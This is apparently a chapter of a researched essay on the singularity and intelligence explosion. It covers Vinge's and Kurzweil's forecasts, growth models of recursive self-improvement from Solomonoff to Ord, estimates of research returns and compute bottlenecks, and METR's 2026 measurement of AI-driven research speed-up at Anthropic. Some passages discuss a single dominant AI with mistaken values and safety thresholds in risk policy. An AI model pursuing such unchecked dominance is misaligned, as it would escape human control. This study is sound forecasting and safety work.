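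Hanson objected even more firmly to the claim that the future would be unknowable. Vinge had compared humans trying to understand superhumans to goldfish trying to understand humans. Hanson replied that goldfish fail because they seem unable to think abstractly at all, whereas people have language and general concepts and can learn at least the outlines of more capable minds. He thought the future would become gradually harder to predict with distance, as usual, with no point beyond which it was unknowable. He complained that the word "unknowable" had stopped many intelligent people from thinking any further, and he asked Vinge to rebuke the fans who used it that way.

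Others described what people might still be able to predict. The physicist Michael Nielsen pointed out that physics would limit any mind, however intelligent, and that researchers can discover such limits in advance. Hal Finney observed that even a butterfly can predict something about people, since it instinctively avoids large animals and some of them do want to catch it. He suggested that we might similarly use arguments from selection and evolution to learn something about superhuman minds we could not otherwise understand. Bostrom thought that if many such minds competed, people could use economic reasoning to predict some of their behaviour, because minds that wasted resources would tend to lose ground to those that did not, whatever else they wanted.

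This kind of prediction depends on competitors. A single dominant AI would face no such pressure, and Bostrom suspected there might be no independent competitors. He argued that we would have to know a dominant AI's values to forecast what it would do, and that those would be its makers' values unless they had made a serious mistake. Such mistakes have since become the subject of a field of research, and the possibility of one makes a world ruled by a single AI harder to predict than a world with many.

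Vinge partly retreated in his replies, reducing his thesis to two points. He held that superhuman intelligence was plausible if technical progress continued for another few years, and that the progress it brought would be "qualitatively less understandable" than past advances. He still leaned towards the stronger claim, but he increasingly found a more level-headed picture plausible, in which a superhuman mind might have a decision-maker at the top that was not much deeper than a person, served by extraordinarily good intuition. He also agreed that people should try to imagine such minds, and said that doing so would be a matter of life and death if change came slowly. Hanson had the stronger argument in this exchange. Vinge's milder claim holds up, but it leaves room for planning, whereas the stronger one would make it pointless to try to influence the outcome.

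Sandberg asked whether technology advances faster than it spreads. If it does, the gap between leaders and everyone else widens, and one small group could become totally dominant. He noted that forces such as trade and open publication work against this, and cited evidence that people were adopting each new technology faster than the last. Vinge guessed that geography would matter less, and that the gaps might exist within every country, perhaps between one city block and the next.

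### If the singularity does not happen

Vinge always treated the singularity as one scenario among several. In his 1998 replies he described the obstacle he then thought most likely, "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law", under which the effectiveness of software rises only with the logarithm of hardware power. Each thousandfold increase in computing power would then bring only the same improvement as the one before. He did not claim that the rule was true, but he suggested testing it by watching how programmers built large systems. If they went on designing them piece by piece, he would bet on the Counterpoint. If they turned to unpredictable methods that resembled biology, the singularity was probably coming.

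In *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, Vinge (2007) described in detail how the singularity could fail to arrive. In his scenario, large software projects fail so badly that no amount of money can hide it. For example, a bug in a fully automatic air-traffic system sends a dozen aircraft to the same point at the same moment, a worse accident than human controllers could easily cause. Demand for faster chips then disappears, and Moore's law fails even though no physical limit is in sight. Vinge called this period the Age of Failed Dreams and imagined elderly nerds in 2040 asking plaintively where the singularity was.

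He then sketched three possible futures. In the first, states return to the nuclear standoff of mutually assured destruction, and a war might end civilisation. In the second, a golden age, the population gently declines and everyone becomes prosperous. In the third, the "Wheel of Time", civilisation falls and recovers again and again. Vinge found the third much more plausible than the golden age. The Long Now Foundation, which hosted the talk, reported in its summary (2007) that he thought it the most probable of the three. He recommended settlements beyond Earth as the best hope for long-term survival.

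On war and peace, the talk usefully corrects the 1993 essay. Vinge thought people tended to forget how narrowly the world had survived the years from 1970 to 1990, when tens of thousands of nuclear weapons might have gone off within days, perhaps without any political decision. He could think of no other threat in which human genius was "so explicitly aimed at our own destruction". A world without superhuman machines would still have those weapons and the rivalries behind them. He still considered the singularity the most likely non-catastrophic outcome.

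### Kurzweil's version

The inventor Ray Kurzweil made the singularity famous with a different forecast. Kurzweil (2005), in *The Six Epochs*, the opening chapter of *The Singularity Is Near*, defines the singularity as a future period of very rapid and deep technological change, whereas Vinge meant the arrival of a particular kind of mind. Kurzweil argues that technology improves exponentially and that most people wrongly extend the present in a straight line. He gives the example of a lake owner who goes on holiday when lily pads cover less than 1% of the water and returns to find that, after seven more doublings, they cover all of it.

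Kurzweil estimates that the rate of fundamental technical innovation doubles every decade, so the twenty-first century will see about a thousand times as much progress as the twentieth. In his view, growth stays finite, and history only appears to rupture to people without enhancements, while those who merge with their technology keep up. He expects the distinction between human and machine to disappear eventually.

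Kurzweil's main evidence is a set of charts showing ever shorter gaps between milestones, from the origin of life to the World Wide Web. Critics charged that he chose the milestones to fit, so he combined fifteen lists by different people and found the same trend. This does not remove the problem, because modern people made all the lists, and they naturally remember more of what happened recently. The physicist Theodore Modis, whose analysis of the lists Kurzweil cites, thinks that real growth follows an S-curve. He would expect at most another hundredfold increase before the curve flattened, rather than the explosion Kurzweil sees beginning.

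Kurzweil has kept to his date. MIT's *Ray Kurzweil ’70 reinforces his optimism in tech progress* (2025) describes an October 2025 lecture in which he predicted that molecule-sized robots would connect brains to the cloud in the 2030s. He said that by 2045 people would have fully merged with AI and their intelligence would have grown a millionfold.

If everyone merged with AI at about the same time, no separate machine would exist to rule over people. But some people would have to merge first, and these early users would be the elite that worried Vinge's reviewer. Smooth global curves are also little help in judging how far ahead any one country or company might be.

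### The forecast in December 2026

| What Vinge expected | By December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Hardware keeps improving after the early 2000s | Happened |
| Builders of the most powerful software turn to methods closer to biology than to engineering | Happened: companies train neural networks whose inner workings nobody designed piece by piece |
| The singularity becomes a commonplace idea | Happened, at least in the technology industry |
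| Automation moves into higher-level jobs | Under way: AI writes most of the code at the leading AI companies |
| The best research groups no longer run short of scientists and engineers | Partly: AI does a growing share of AI research, under human direction |
| Technological unemployment becomes widespread and lasting | Not so far |
| A mind surpasses humans in every intellectual and creative respect | Not yet |
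| Progress runs away within months or days | Not so far |

Vinge's dates have held up much better than Good's. In the essay's abstract, he predicted that the means to create superhuman intelligence would exist "within thirty years", a period that ended in March 2023, but the range he gave in the text runs to the end of 2030. AI systems now outperform people at much demanding intellectual work, which few people in 1993 would have expected by 2030. They don't yet meet the standard Vinge stated in 2007, which was to surpass humans "in every intellectual and creative dimension".

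Vinge was less accurate about the route to superhuman intelligence. Pure AI has advanced much further than intelligence amplification, which he had called the easier route. Billions of people have joined the internet without it becoming a superhuman intelligence, and neither brain implants nor biological enhancement has produced a superhumanly intelligent person. The internet did contribute in a way he did not describe, by supplying much of the text AI systems learn from.

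It is too early to judge Kurzweil's 2045 forecast, but some of his earlier ones can be checked. In 2005 he expected scientists to understand every region of the brain in detail within two decades, and he expected this to lead to effective software models of human intelligence by the mid-2020s. Capable AI arrived roughly on his schedule, but without the understanding of the brain that he thought would make it possible. He also expected nanotechnology in the 2020s that could make almost any product from cheap raw materials, and there is little sign of it.

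Vinge's claim that nobody could stop the process is harder to judge. As he predicted, companies and states have kept building stronger AI while many of their own leaders warn about it. But he also made the stronger claim that even frightened governments acting together would fail to stop it, which remains untested because the leading states have not yet tried to stop together.

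## Mathematical models of self-improvement, from Solomonoff to Ord

Good, Vinge and their critics argued mostly in words, and terms like "better" and "soon" are too vague to settle whether a system's self-improvement would speed up or slow down. Since the 1980s, computer scientists and economists have modeled self-improvement with equations. The equations can't show that an intelligence explosion will happen, but they identify the quantities that would decide it, and researchers have begun to estimate some of these.

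The simplest model comes from Ray Solomonoff's *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985). In a simplified version, computers double in speed every two years until programs running on them take over designing the next ones. Each doubling then halves the time the next one takes, so the speed becomes infinite after 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years.

Solomonoff, a pioneer of the theory of machine learning, used a slower and more detailed version himself. He assumed that the price of computing power halved every four years, and that the rate of this fall was proportional to the size of the computer science community, both human and artificial. Call that size *c*, the computing power that a dollar buys *x*, and the yearly spending on artificial scientists *R*:

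- growth of *c* per year = *R* · *x*
- percentage growth rate of *x* = 0.173 · *c*

The number 0.173 gives a doubling every four years when *c* is 1. Spending, *R*, is scaled so that *R* = 1 would buy as much capacity in one year, at the starting price, as the whole human community has. The community becomes infinitely large after about 4½ years when *R* = 1, 11 years when *R* = 0.1, and about 21½ years when *R* = 0.01. Cutting spending a hundredfold therefore makes the wait less than five times as long.

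Solomonoff did not believe in the infinity his model predicted. He wrote that an infinity in science usually means that the equations have broken down. But he thought that the community could well grow a hundredfold before they did, and he asked readers to imagine relativity, cars, space rockets, fusion bombs and computers all arriving in a single year. He added that people had had decades to decide how to use nuclear energy and had not done very well.

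The roboticist Hans Moravec later worked out how much acceleration the argument needs. If the nth generation of machines works n² times as fast as the first, the generations take two years, six months, less than three months and so on, and an infinite number of them fit into 3.3 years. If it works only n times as fast, the total time has no limit, although the first thousand generations take only 15 years. Toby Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* reports that Moravec found the border between these two cases at n·log(n)·log(log(n)) and so on, a speed-up only slightly greater than n.

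Kurzweil doubted that a finite world could produce infinite knowledge, so he preferred an equation without a singularity, in which *A* grows at a rate proportional to *A*·log(*A*). This could happen, for example, if *A* were the number of AI researchers and each became slightly more productive as the number of colleagues rose. The exponent in the growth curve then grows exponentially, so *A* grows much faster than in ordinary exponential growth but is finite on every date.

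### The standard model

Most recent work starts from an equation that the economist Charles Jones proposed in 1995 for the growth of knowledge. Economists call his theory *semi-endogenous*, because growth comes from research within the economy but continues only as long as something else, such as the population, keeps growing. Applied to AI, the equation is:

rate of improvement in *A* = δ · *L*^λ · *A*^(1−β)

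*A* is the quality of AI software, which most authors measure as efficiency, or how much work a program does with a given amount of computing power. *L* is the amount of research labour, and δ is a constant that measures how productive that labour is.

The exponent λ (lambda) describes how well researchers work in parallel. If λ is 0.6, doubling their number raises output by only 52%, because some duplicate each other's work or have to wait for each other. The exponent β (beta) describes how much harder improvements become to find. If β is 0.4 and the number of researchers stays the same, each doubling of software quality lowers its percentage growth rate by 24%.

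With human researchers, then, growth slows unless somebody keeps hiring. Full automation removes that requirement. If *C* is the computing power, or compute, available to run AI researchers, the labour they supply is:

*L* = *C* · *A*

More efficient software lets the same chips run more AI researchers. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) estimate how many a company could run in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*. OpenAI can generate about ten trillion tokens (fragments of words) a day, and an AI system uses about half a million on a task that takes a human researcher a day. If expert-level AI cost no more to run than today's systems, OpenAI would have the equivalent of about 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten, compared with the thousands that the leading companies now employ.

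Putting *C*·*A* in place of *L* and dividing by *A* gives the percentage growth rate:

growth rate of *A* = δ · *C*^λ · *A*^(λ−β)

If *C* is fixed, the pattern of growth depends on whether λ is larger than β. The ratio λ/β, usually written *r*, is the returns to research effort. When *r* is above 1, the growing workforce outweighs the growing difficulty and growth accelerates. When *r* is exactly 1, growth is exponential, and when it is below 1, growth slows down. Some papers, including Ord's, use *r* for the exponent 1+λ−β instead. Both quantities equal 1 when λ = β, but otherwise they generally differ. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4, for example, the ratio is 1.5 and the exponent is 1.2.

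### A worked example

Suppose λ is 0.6, β is 0.4 and the first doubling of software quality takes 12 months. Each doubling multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.2, or 1.15, so the next one takes 0.87 times as long. The doublings take 12 months, 10.4 months, 9.1 months and so on, and the infinite series adds up to about 93 months. Swapping the two values makes each doubling take 1.15 times as long as the last.

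| λ and β | Returns (λ/β) | Length of each doubling | Time to improve 1,000-fold | Time to improve a million-fold | Time to infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 and 0.4 | 1.5 | 0.87 times the last | 70 months | 87 months | 93 months |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 1 | Always 12 months | 10 years | 20 years | Never |
| 0.4 and 0.6 | 0.67 | 1.15 times the last | 20 years | 101 years | Never |

A small change in two numbers that nobody can measure well can change the result from eight years to a century. Even in the bottom row, software never stops improving. This is because the equation sets no upper limit, and it isn't evidence that real software has none.

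The top row also shows why progress can accelerate even as it gets harder. The workforce doubles with each doubling of quality, but the time each doubling takes falls by only 13%, so each one uses 1.74 times as many researcher-months as the one before. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) makes the same point about research in general, where each advance can take more work even as the time between advances shrinks.

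The model counts researchers and ignores differences in their ability. Ord calls the result an efficiency explosion, or a labour explosion, and thinks it may be a lower bound, because AI researchers could also spend their time making AI more intelligent. Solomonoff had a similar thought just after finishing his article. He believed two experts would achieve more as a single mind than as colleagues, because the parts of one large machine could share ideas in full detail, so enlarging a machine n times would make it much more than n times as productive. *What Improves, Who Drives It* notes that AI agents can keep getting better at their tasks while the procedure that improves them stays the same, which is a reason to be cautious about predicting faster growth.

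### Estimates of the returns to research

A real laboratory would face obstacles that the worked example leaves out. Chan and colleagues identify four: diminishing returns, limits on compute and data, tasks that are hard to automate, and processes that simply take time. They think the existing evidence, though preliminary and mixed, is consistent with AI overcoming all of them.

Diminishing returns have received the most study. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill (2025) estimated *r* for computer vision, language models and reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error. They measured research effort by the number of published papers and compared its growth with that of software efficiency. If effort doubles once while efficiency doubles twice, *r* is 2.

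The central estimates were between 1.2 and 1.9, which would mean acceleration in all three fields, but the uncertainty is large. The 90% range for language models was about 1.1 to 3.2, while the ranges for the other two fields extended below 1, in one case to 0.38.

Chan and colleagues averaged these results to get λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, and calculated that each doubling would take 76% as long as the last. If the first took 4.5 months, progress would be ten times as fast after about 17 months, and a year's progress at today's pace would take five weeks. In the same calculation, progress becomes infinitely fast only about two months later, so the last part can't describe anything real.

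The average for λ is odd because Jones's theory normally limits λ to 1 or less, on the grounds that researchers working at the same time get in each other's way. A value of 1.40 would mean that they help each other so much that doubling their number multiplies output by 2.6. More likely, the estimate attributes to researchers some gains that came from elsewhere. Chan and colleagues suggest growth in compute as one possible source. All the data come from years when compute was growing very fast, and some software improvements, such as the transformer design behind today's language models, help much more when a company has a lot of compute. With compute fixed, *r* would be lower.

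Other errors work in the opposite direction. Most estimates ignore improvements made after a model's main training run. Counting papers misses ideas from neighbouring fields, such as the "residual connections" used in language models, which draw heavily on work in computer vision. If those fields grew more slowly than the one being measured, including them would lower the measured growth in effort and raise *r*.

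Ho and Whitfill also tried a second method, using OpenAI's inputs from 2022 to 2025. Each year, the company's compute spending grew about 3.7-fold, its staff grew about 2.3-fold, and the efficiency of language models roughly tripled. If compute is given two-thirds of the weight, its approximate share of research spending, *r* is about 0.96. The two methods therefore give estimates on opposite sides of the threshold, and neither estimate is precise enough to rule out the other.

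### The compute bottleneck

Even an *r* well above 1 might not sustain a software-only explosion, because researchers need compute to run experiments and the explosion would multiply researchers without adding chips. Ho and Whitfill consider a common economic formula in which researchers and compute can partly replace each other. If compute accounts for two-thirds of research output, *r* has to be divided by three. Their range of 1.2 to 1.9 then becomes 0.4 to 0.63, and progress fades across the whole range.

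How well labour can replace compute is therefore at least as important as *r*. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution. When it is above 1, plenty of one input can make up for a shortage of the other. When it is below 1, the scarce input eventually limits output, however much of the other there is. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated it from 27 yearly observations of how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek divided their resources from 2014 to 2024.

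Compute became much cheaper relative to wages over those years, and the companies used far more of it per employee. Taken at face value, this gives an elasticity of 2.58, so AI researchers could largely make up for a shortage of chips. But the models also grew, and if a useful experiment has to be nearly as large as the best current model, the price of an experiment rose faster than wages. When Whitfill and Wu counted experiments instead of raw compute, they got −0.10. Their model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that more researchers add nothing without more experiments.

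With the high elasticity, an explosion is possible if λ is larger than β, but with the low one it is possible only if β is negative, meaning that ideas become easier to find as software improves. In that case a fixed staff of humans could already produce an explosion, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

Their data can't settle the question. They had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always one-third of training compute at every company, based on one news report about OpenAI in 2024. Any other constant fraction would give the same result, but if the fraction changed over time, the estimate based on experiments could be badly distorted.

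Researchers need to test whether small experiments predict the behaviour of large models. If so, clever researchers can learn a great deal from few chips. Some extrapolations from very small training runs already succeed, and AI researchers might invent better methods of extrapolation. Ho and Whitfill propose randomly assigning research teams different compute budgets and comparing how much each team discovers. Only a few companies could run such an experiment at the scale of the best models.

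A bottleneck that prevents an explosion in the mathematical sense can still leave room for a very large speed-up. In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, Tom Davidson of Forethought considers a case in which the elasticity is about 0.83, slightly below the critical value. With an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers, software progress would then reach a maximum speed-up of about 30 times, and a year's progress would take 12 days.

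### Data, unautomated tasks and waiting

There is much less evidence on the remaining frictions. According to Chan and colleagues, the supply of internet text will grow too slowly after 2028 to support even the present rate of progress. Models can generate their own training data wherever a computer can check the answers. This includes parts of AI research but much less of biology, where many answers come from slow and expensive experiments.

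Nobody has good data on which research tasks will resist automation. Chan and colleagues cite a theoretical result that automating both software and hardware research fast enough could produce an explosion even if some tasks remain unautomated. The result doesn't establish that companies will automate the other tasks that fast.

Some work also has to be done in sequence, but Jones's equation doesn't limit how many people can usefully work at once. It therefore implies that infinitely many researchers would make infinite progress immediately. Ho and Whitfill point out that even infinitely many copies of Alec Radford, a celebrated AI researcher, could not make infinite progress in five minutes, because they would have to wait for their experiments to finish. The economist Phil Trammell has proposed a variant in which the current quality of the software limits how much progress additional researchers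 can add at any moment, which is more realistic but harder to estimate.

### How strong the loop is now

All the estimates of *r* concern a future in which AI does all the work. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues ask how strong the loop is while humans still do part of it. They look for "self-sustaining acceleration", in which AI progress would keep speeding up even if the number of human researchers, the training compute and other outside inputs stopped growing.

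Their method is to follow an improvement around the loop. Better algorithms make AI more capable, more capable AI adds to research effort, and more research effort produces better algorithms. Each link has an elasticity, the percentage change in its output when its input rises by 1%. The strength of the loop is the product of these elasticities, so the loop can be weak if one is close to zero, even if the others are large. Allowing for diminishing returns, acceleration sustains itself when the product is above 1. For the fully automated model described earlier, this condition reduces to λ/β > 1.

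Cunningham and colleagues then put in rough numbers:

- **Return to research:** Algorithmic efficiency and research effort both tripled each year, so the return is about 1.
- **Effect of algorithms on capability:** This is about 6.5 on the scale of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many AI tests into one score.
- **Effect of capability on research:** Nobody knows this number, so they calculated how large it would have to be. To bring the product up to 1, each additional point on the index must raise research productivity by about 15%.

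For comparison, they used the 16-point difference between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic's staff had estimated that AI made them four times as productive, or about 9% more productive per point. The strength of the loop would then be a little under 0.6. To reach the threshold, productivity would have had to rise about tenfold over the same 16 points.

Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is probably too high, so the loop may have been weaker still. But 9% is an average over the whole period, and they think the effect is growing, since each new point now seems to help researchers more than earlier points did. In a note published by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, two of the economists call the calibration a very loose first draft and say they can't rule out an extended and rapid acceleration.

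The loop could also pass the threshold by improving only the abilities that help with AI research. Cunningham and colleagues think this "narrow" acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one, with breakthroughs in programming and mathematics alongside slow progress in messier fields. The acceleration might also be brief. If AI could improve only some of the steps in training a model, Amdahl's law would apply, and progress would stall once the remaining steps used most of the compute.

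Compute is not fixed, either. A company with better AI earns more, attracts more investment and buys more chips, which adds a slower feedback loop through the economy. Companies also learn from each other, so the loop within each company might be too weak to sustain itself while the loop across the whole industry is strong enough. Progress would then accelerate for everyone who could copy the improvements, and one company would be less likely to get far ahead.

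### Ord's theorem

Jones's equation has another weakness, which better data would not fix. It treats improvement as continuous, so that AI researchers benefit from each discovery the instant they make it. In reality they have to build, train and test the improved system first. Ord compares this with a microphone 30 metres from its loudspeaker. The sound takes about a tenth of a second to come back, so the howl builds up in steps. Those steps are so short that a smooth curve is a good approximation, but a step in AI research can last for months.

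He therefore treats the length of each loop, the generation time, as a separate quantity. Let T₁, T₂, T₃ and so on be the generation times, and let the gains be the amounts by which *A* rises in each loop. Ord proves that *A* reaches infinity on a finite date if, and only if, two conditions hold:

1. The generation times add up to a finite total.
2. The gains add up to infinity.

If the generation times have no finite total, only a finite number of loops can finish before any given date. Each adds a finite amount, so *A* is still finite on that date. If the gains have a finite total, *A* never rises by more than that total. If the generation times have a finite total and the gains do not, infinitely many loops finish before some date, and together they take *A* past every finite level.

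Doing extremely well on one condition can't make up for failing the other. Ord illustrates this with two processes. In the first, the loops take 1 year, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, and each loop multiplies *A* by 2 to the power of *A*. In the second, the loops are slightly shorter (the nth takes 1/n^1.01 years), but they add only 1, then 1/2, then 1/3 and so on to *A*. If both start with *A* = 1, then after four loops, or just over two years, *A* is about 3 in the second process and a 620-digit number in the first. Yet only the second process has a singularity, which arrives after about a century.

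A mathematical singularity is therefore a poor guide to how dangerous a process is, and its absence is no reassurance.

### Growth with a minimum generation time

Any lower limit on the generation time rules out a singularity. If every loop takes at least three months, roughly the length of a long training run today, at most four loops fit into a year and forty into a decade, so *A* stays finite.

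*A* can still grow faster than exponentially. If each three-month loop adds *A*² to *A*, then *A* goes from 1 to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and about 3.3 million in 15 months, with a larger percentage gain each time. The continuous version of this equation reaches infinity after three months.

The same problem affects the worked example in which the doublings added up to 93 months. The tenth doubling ends in month 70, and the eleventh takes only three months. From then on, the equation increasingly relies on AI researchers using improvements that are still in training. The thousandfold gain by month 70 is at least conceivable, but the infinity in month 93 results from modelling progress as a smooth curve.

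Ord thinks there is very likely a floor on generation times. Some loops are short, since an AI agent can rewrite the software tools around it in seconds, but these loops change only a small part of the system and soon run out of improvements. Designing a better main training run takes months, and replacing the machines that print computer chips can take decades. Forethought's *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* argues that better algorithms have repeatedly made training runs and experiments more efficient, so AI could keep shortening them. Both views can be right, because generation times could fall a long way, with progress accelerating throughout, and then stop falling.

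If each loop also improves *A* by a constant percentage, Ord expects the explosion to have several phases. Progress starts at the exponential rate set by human researchers. As AI takes over, loops get shorter and the growth rate climbs. Once the loops can't get any shorter, growth is exponential again, but at a much higher rate. Finally, growth slows as *A* approaches a ceiling. The laws of physics might set that ceiling, but so might the limits of silicon chips, neural networks or the available training data, so an explosion could end well short of the greatest possible intelligence.

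### Consequences for measurement and for rivals

The theorem makes an explosion harder to recognise. If AI improved by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after, Jones's equation would suggest a coming singularity. Ord shows that the pattern could continue forever without one. A singularity depends on the whole future course of the process, so no measurement over a limited period can confirm it or rule it out. An *r* above 1 today is evidence of acceleration, but it doesn't show how long it will last.

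The choice of measure can also mislead. Engineers often track the average time a machine runs between failures, which rises towards infinity as the machine approaches perfect reliability, although nothing dramatic has happened. Ord warns that a popular measure of AI, the length of the tasks a system can complete, behaves in much the same way. It could become infinite once an AI had fully mastered the kinds of task in the test, even if it still lacked creativity or the ability to learn from a few examples.

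Ord suggests that governments might require the leading AI companies to report their generation times. These reports would usefully supplement estimates of *r*, because a company can directly observe a falling generation time. The generation time also affects how long outsiders would have to react between one system and the next.

The theorem doesn't affect the dividing line at *r* = 1. With or without a floor, progress in the standard model speeds up above that line and slows down below it. The theorem also doesn't weaken the case for worrying about one dominant actor, because that case doesn't depend on progress reaching infinity. Ord gives the example of AI that makes research ten times as fast, with no further acceleration, so that a decade of progress takes one year. A rival six months behind the leader would then be five years behind at today's rate of progress, even if its own research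 had sped up just as much.

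## The measured speed-up of AI research at Anthropic, 2026

The equations do not determine how much faster AI research goes now that AI does part of it, so this has to be measured. In November 2026, METR published the first independent estimate of this speed-up to use a leading AI company's internal data. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and that AI was probably the main reason.

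### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, funded by donations. It accepts no payment from the companies it evaluates, though they give it free use of their models (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*). Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when it invited METR in. On 12 September, during the visit, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the whole industry to slow down.

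METR's study ran from 12 August to 29 October and took about two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and studied internal figures on test scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. It also saw Anthropic's own analyses of how much AI was speeding up its work. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that METR did not have unrestricted access to the company's systems or its unreleased models.

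Anthropic was allowed to remove any non-public information from the published version of METR's report, and METR was allowed to disclose that Anthropic had done so. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that the company redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic's reason was that the material could help other developers go faster. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organizations were unsure how to combine it.

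### The estimate

In its headline comparison, METR looked at how steeply Anthropic's scores rose from March 2024 to October 2025 and in the year from October 2025. The scores are from AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. This kind of index estimates the difficulty of each test and the ability of each model together, so models that took different tests can be placed on one scale.

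| Analysis | Pace since October 2025, relative to the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| Main estimate from AECI | 1.9 times (95% interval: 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Range across other reasonable methods | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

At 1.9 times the old pace, Anthropic made nearly two years' worth of progress in one year. The 95% interval accounts for noise in the data but assumes the method is correct. The wider range comes from changing the method, and its low end is close to no acceleration.

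METR offers two explanations for the drop to 1.4 when it included other companies' models, and does not choose between them. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, in which case 1.9 probably exaggerates the change. Other companies may instead tune their models more closely to the tests, which would make the comparison unfair to Anthropic.

In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic had earlier published a figure of about 1.7, and that newer internal models raised it to 1.9. He thinks someone looking only at the public models could still argue that a single model had jumped ahead while the underlying pace stayed the same. People who follow only released models will therefore be late to see an acceleration.

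The result also depends on the convention that every point on the index represents an equal amount of progress. This raises Chalmers's problem that rescaling a measure of intelligence can turn steady growth into accelerating growth, or the reverse. The index covers tasks with clear instructions and answers that a computer can usually check, so METR limits its conclusion to "well-specified tasks".

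### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR guesses, with substantial uncertainty, that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If the pace has doubled, this implies that without AI's help Anthropic would be going about 1.2 times as fast as before. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the change, but it thinks other factors probably influenced the first part of the speed-up, in late 2025. It also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year.

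The claims about AI's share and about bottlenecks matter most for an intelligence explosion, but they are the hardest for outsiders to check because Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for both. METR's judgement deserves some weight because it has published results unflattering to AI tools and, according to Mowshowitz, its staff did not expect to find a substantial acceleration. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

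### A threshold of two

Under Anthropic's safety policy, AI has "dramatically accelerated" progress when two conditions hold. Overall progress must be twice as fast as the fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed much to research, and the automation of research must be a plausible cause (Cotra, 2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*).

Anthropic wrote in its public risk report of August 2026 that AI had sped up its research considerably, though "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company was less certain in a private version, which gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but conceded that the overall speed-up might plausibly have passed two. METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied a speed-up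 by a factor of 1.97.

Alongside its assessment, METR published a second report, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed with Anthropic that the mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold. Anthropic has since told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra reads METR's findings as showing that Anthropic already has.

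The interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, so nobody can say whether the company's speed-up is above or below two. A threshold that triggers precautions would work better if it took effect at the lower end of the uncertainty, because otherwise the company can keep reporting that it has not quite reached the threshold.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI report about themselves

Anthropic had published its own evidence before METR arrived. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code the company merged into its codebase, compared with a few per cent before February 2025. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. On the most open-ended tasks, Claude succeeded 76% of the time in May, as judged by a Claude model, up 50 percentage points in six months.

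In one of its more direct tests of research, Anthropic gives each new Claude model the code for training a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4 made it about three times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. Anthropic warns against treating these results as real-world training speed-ups, because they depend on how inefficient the original code was.

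In another experiment, Claude agents worked on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The goal was to close the gap between what the weak supervisor could do alone and what the strong model could do after training on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, for about $18,000 in compute, and designed every experiment themselves. But people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the method did not transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells.

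OpenAI gives a similar account. Its *Research acceleration* (September 2026) announced that the company had built an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Its researchers were writing code faster and running more experiments, but it expected overall progress to speed up less because research has many other bottlenecks. People still choose the priorities and decide which results to pursue.

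A second instalment in November, subtitled "The jagged frontier", showed how uneven the agents' abilities are. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) separates the inputs to research, such as agent use and its cost relative to wages, from the activity itself and from the outputs, which include experiments and an OpenAI version of the capabilities index. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agents completed 46% of research tasks of two to four hours without help. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex programming tasks on inference, the process of running a trained model. Some researchers used up to $23,000 worth of agents a day.

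That cost matters to the self-improvement loop because research agents need chips to run. A company that spends thousands of dollars a day on one researcher's agents has less compute left for that researcher's experiments.

### Why lines of code overstate productivity

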